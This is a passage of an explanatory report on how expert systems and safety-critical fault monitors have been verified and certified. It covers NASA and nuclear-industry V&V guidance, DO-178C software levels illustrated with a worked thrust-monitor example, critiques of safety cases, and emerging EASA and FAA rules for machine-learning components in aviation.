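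Kelley and colleagues preferred to adapt the existing rules instead of writing a separate set. Most of the existing rules already applied to expert systems, and it was often unclear where an expert system ended and ordinary software began.

### Training without enforcement

To improve matters, the same group then taught a four-day workshop that covered more than fifty techniques, as French and colleagues describe. When they contacted a few students several weeks later, the most common answer was that the students had not yet had a chance to use any of the techniques.

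The group worked directly with two NASA projects for six to eight months. One was the Bus Loss Smart System, which helped flight controllers diagnose electrical faults on the Shuttle. Its developers ran the controllers' simulation scripts and about ten special cases, and considered testing finished when the program passed. Even if ten such cases were a random sample of real faults and the program passed them all, it could still get up to about 26% of faults wrong, at 95% confidence.

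The group proposed simulating at least one failure on every electrical bus (a line that distributes power) and recording errors by severity, with a missed failure as the worst. The project drafted requirements and a design, but formal testing had not begun when the group left, and the developers did not seem to follow the plan as closely as the group had hoped. The second project was to assess prototypes for the station's control centre. None of them was checked for correctness, because the station's design had changed.

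French and colleagues call their results "moderately successful at best". They had expected cost to be the obstacle, but the projects also had no defined and enforced process, so nobody had to keep using the methods after the consultants left.

### The guidance of the 1990s

NASA's Goddard centre had its own method for developing expert systems through a series of prototypes. Gilstrap's *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* proposed making written requirements mandatory for the centre's most critical projects, but only after prototypes had settled the main uncertainties. Gilstrap thought it was too early for standards because nobody had enough experience to write them. The paper also considered it unreasonable to demand that an expert system pass every test, since human experts make mistakes too. Tolerating some failures may be acceptable for a system that only gives advice, but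 when software acts on its own, it matters a great deal which tests it fails.

Road engineers had similar problems. The Federal Highway Administration's draft *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) said that most expert systems had not been adequately tested. Working largely with pen and paper, its team checked a 327-rule program for maintaining road surfaces and found programming errors unknown to the program's developers and users.

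The most thorough guidance came from the nuclear industry. Science Applications International Corporation wrote the eight-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316, 1995) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute. The guidelines assessed 153 conventional techniques against 52 types of defect. The techniques worked well on every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts about the plant and needed extra methods.

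Choosing among the techniques was a problem in itself, because the user's manual lists at least 21 that could catch any given type of defect. It therefore offers 16 packages of methods. According to the fifth volume, the choice depends on three things:

- the stage of development;
- the part under test, such as the rules, the inference engine or conventional code;
- how strict the checks must be, given the system's complexity and the integrity it needs.

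Each package sets out which methods to use, in what order, what skills the checkers need, and when to accept, conditionally accept or reject the system. For the knowledge base, the methods include tracing requirements to individual rules, inspecting the rules for particular kinds of error, and checking their meaning against separate engineering information. The sixth volume adds a way to choose test scenarios, including a set of trusted ones to rerun after changes.

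Unusually, the project also tested some of its advice. The fourth volume reports a three-day experiment with 20 participants and two real nuclear expert systems, one for tracking emergency procedures and one for assessing plant safety. Half of the participants checked the rules by hand and half used automated tools. Preece reports in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that those with tools found almost twice as many of the planted faults, in 18% less time and with half as many false reports. Participants found 59% of the faults with a real checker and 69% with a simulated one that could also use the extra engineering information but had not yet been built.

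Preece found only four other studies of how well such methods worked. In one, researchers at the University of Minnesota planted errors in a 41-rule program for chip manufacturing. This is the share each method found:

| Stage at which the error arose | Simple rule checker | Structural tests | Functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Design | 27% | 68% | 92% |
| Implementation | 19% | 74% | 62% |

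Testing did well partly because the program was small enough to test exhaustively and the checker could only compare rules in pairs. A French study used a 207-rule program for diagnosing aerospace faults. Three tools together found at least 61% of the planted faults, and fewer than 29% of the faults they found were detected by more than one tool. This supports combining methods, but Preece considered the overall evidence very limited. None of the studies evaluated formal proof.

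NUREG/CR-6316 was a contractor's report and never became a separate licensing rule for expert systems. The NRC's guides for safety software instead endorse general software standards from the IEEE, an engineers' association. The American standards agency also treated expert systems as one topic within its general guidance on checking software (NIST, 1996). The result was close to what Kelley and colleagues had recommended, except that most of the special methods for rules received little further attention.

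### A fault monitor in the aircraft process

To get an airliner's systems approved, engineers first list the ways each function can fail and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how rare the failure must be and the level of rigour required for the software. The industry standard DO-178C sets the number of objectives developers must meet at each level.

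| Effect | Average frequency allowed | Usual software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The frequencies apply to random equipment failures. Testers can't show that software errors are as rare as one per billion hours, so the standard requires evidence about how the team developed and checked the code.

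A monitor that cuts off fuel when an engine produces far more thrust than the pilot has asked for creates two separate hazards. Monitors like this stopped both engines on two airliners after landing. The figures here are invented to show how the two hazards differ.

A missed detection does harm only if an engine runs away first. If a runaway occurs once per million flight hours and would be catastrophic if undetected, the monitor can miss one runaway in 1,000 and still meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

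A false activation can cause harm without any other fault. Stopping one engine in flight might count as major, but stopping both could be catastrophic. Suppose each engine's monitor activates falsely once per 100,000 hours. If the monitors fail independently, both will activate falsely in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is acceptable. But if one false activation in 100 has a cause that affects both engines, a double shutdown will occur about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times more often than is acceptable.

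The designers could let the monitor act only when the aircraft is on the ground. If the signal wrongly shows "on the ground" in flight one time in 10,000, for reasons unrelated to the monitor's own errors, the double shutdown in flight becomes rare enough. However, the signal may also wrongly show "in the air" during a landing, and the monitor will then ignore a real runaway. If that also happens one time in 10,000, it uses up a tenth of the allowance for missed detections.

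The two hazards can also lead to different software levels. If missed detections are the only hazard considered, the process may allow a level below A, because an independent engine control has to fail first. The false double shutdown has no such protection, so the monitor's software would normally need level A. A team that listed only missed detections could easily check the software too lightly.

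Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the monitor cuts the fuel when the aircraft is on the ground, the lever is back and the thrust is high, this takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition with only that condition false. Level B needs two tests for this decision, and level C could need only one.

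A monitor could pass all four tests and still shut down healthy engines after a quick pull on the levers, because the code would meet its requirement. The aircraft process therefore also calls for validation of the requirements themselves. For this monitor, that would include checking how fast a healthy engine slows down when a pilot moves the lever as quickly as possible.

### Spacecraft reviews and nuclear separation

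Spacecraft have no direct equivalent of an airliner's certificate, and a space agency often decides whether its own mission is ready. At NASA, review panels examine fault management at the same milestones as the rest of the design. They can ask which faults the team has listed, who may inhibit a response, and which tests used the real hardware.

Larger missions also need independent verification and validation by a team outside the project. In the early 2000s, Nelson and Pecheur reported that NASA required this for crewed missions and for anything costing more than 100 million dollars. NASA has since tied the requirement to a project's category and the risk class of its payload. Nelson and Pecheur also recommended budgeting for the independent team early, a lesson they drew from a cancelled Shuttle launch-control project. The team's independence is limited when only one engineer understands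 a component, because the team may have to rely on that engineer's account of how it fails.

Nuclear regulators instead keep a reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling, separate from control and advisory systems. US rules require the protection system to keep working if the ordinary control system fails. Advisory software can receive the protection system's readings through devices that stop electrical faults and interference from passing back to it. The software should have no way to stop a protective action. Both programs in the nuclear experiment were advisory aids of this kind.

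This separation lets a plant use an expert system without proving it to the standard of the shutdown equipment. But the system can still cause harm by misleading operators. If it wrongly reports that the reactor has plenty of water, operators might cut back the cooling, as they did at Three Mile Island without any such advice. Developers therefore have to consider what operators would do if they believed a wrong message.

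### Arguing that a monitor is safe

Some regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required one for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988.

The main claim might be that the thrust monitor will not stop both engines in flight more often than the rules allow. One supporting claim would be that the ground signal is wrong no more than one time in 10,000, backed by service data. Another would be that healthy engines never trip the monitor, backed by recordings of landings. The argument must also include reasons why this evidence is enough. A reviewer might then notice that no pilot in the recordings pulled the levers back quickly.

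Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies accidents, objected in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away signs of danger. An earlier example was the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had failed to deal with the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

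Haddon-Cave's review proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, one of the engineers who examined the backpack program, have since proposed that safety cases should list "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, with an answer to each. For the thrust monitor, one defeater would be that a bounced landing could make the ground signal flicker.

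Defenders can also reply that a checklist has the same weakness. A team with 71 objectives to meet has every reason to look for evidence that it has met them, and a list written for all software won't mention bounced landings. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Leveson's criticism. Defeaters help only if somebody with enough time and independence looks for them, and a team can fill the section with doubts it already knows how to dismiss.

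### Rules for components that learn

Aircraft approval depends on tracing each function from a written requirement to the code and its tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that this is difficult for machine learning because developers train a model on data instead of writing out each decision. The joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began by reviewing why existing standards were not enough, and the review was published as SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

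The coverage rules illustrate the problem. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every input, so one test can run nearly all of it. Full coverage would show very little about whether the network recognises a runaway engine, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of trained values, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

EASA, the European regulator, bases its approach on "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) quotes it as calling for evidence that the data are correct and representative, and that what a model learns from a sample will carry over to data it has not seen. For example, if 20 of 10,000 recorded landings took place in extreme cold, a network could get all 20 wrong and still score 99.8%. The developers would have to notice the shortage of cold-weather landings, then collect more data or restrict where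 the aircraft may use the monitor.

In a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) says that, in addition to the usual safety assessment, applicants should define the conditions in which the system will work and show that it copes with abnormal inputs. They must also explain its outputs in a way that suits the user and watch for declining performance after it enters service. EASA adds that human oversight takes more than putting a person "in the loop", because people need a workable role with suitable alerts, training and means of override. Conventional monitors need much of this too, but their logic is fixed, so a reviewer can read the limit that produced an alarm.

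As of September 2026, these rules were still proposals. EASA published its first draft rules on 10 November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

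A 2024 roadmap from the FAA, the American regulator, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. If a model stays fixed after approval, the version in service can at least be the one that engineers tested. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the FAA is still developing guidance on how to adapt existing standards.

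Both regulators could draw on a draft industry standard known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE released the draft for comment in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but a EUROCAE work list gives a target of 31 December 2026.

How much evidence a learned fault monitor would need depends partly on its authority. EASA's lowest level for systems with a direct user covers those that help a person analyse information or decide. The next level covers systems that act under human oversight, and the highest covers those that act with little or no chance for a person to intervene. A program that suggests likely causes to a pilot would probably fall into the lowest of these levels. A network that cut off an engine's fuel within a second would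 be much closer to the highest, which the November 2025 proposal does not cover.

In June 2026 EASA extended its draft technical guidance to that highest level and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or models, bringing programs like the old expert systems back under special guidance. The EU's AI Act, which EASA's proposals are meant to fit, does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people, so an ordinary temperature limit should stay under the conventional process. A program like Livingstone could well count as AI because it infers its diagnoses, even though it learns nothing from data.
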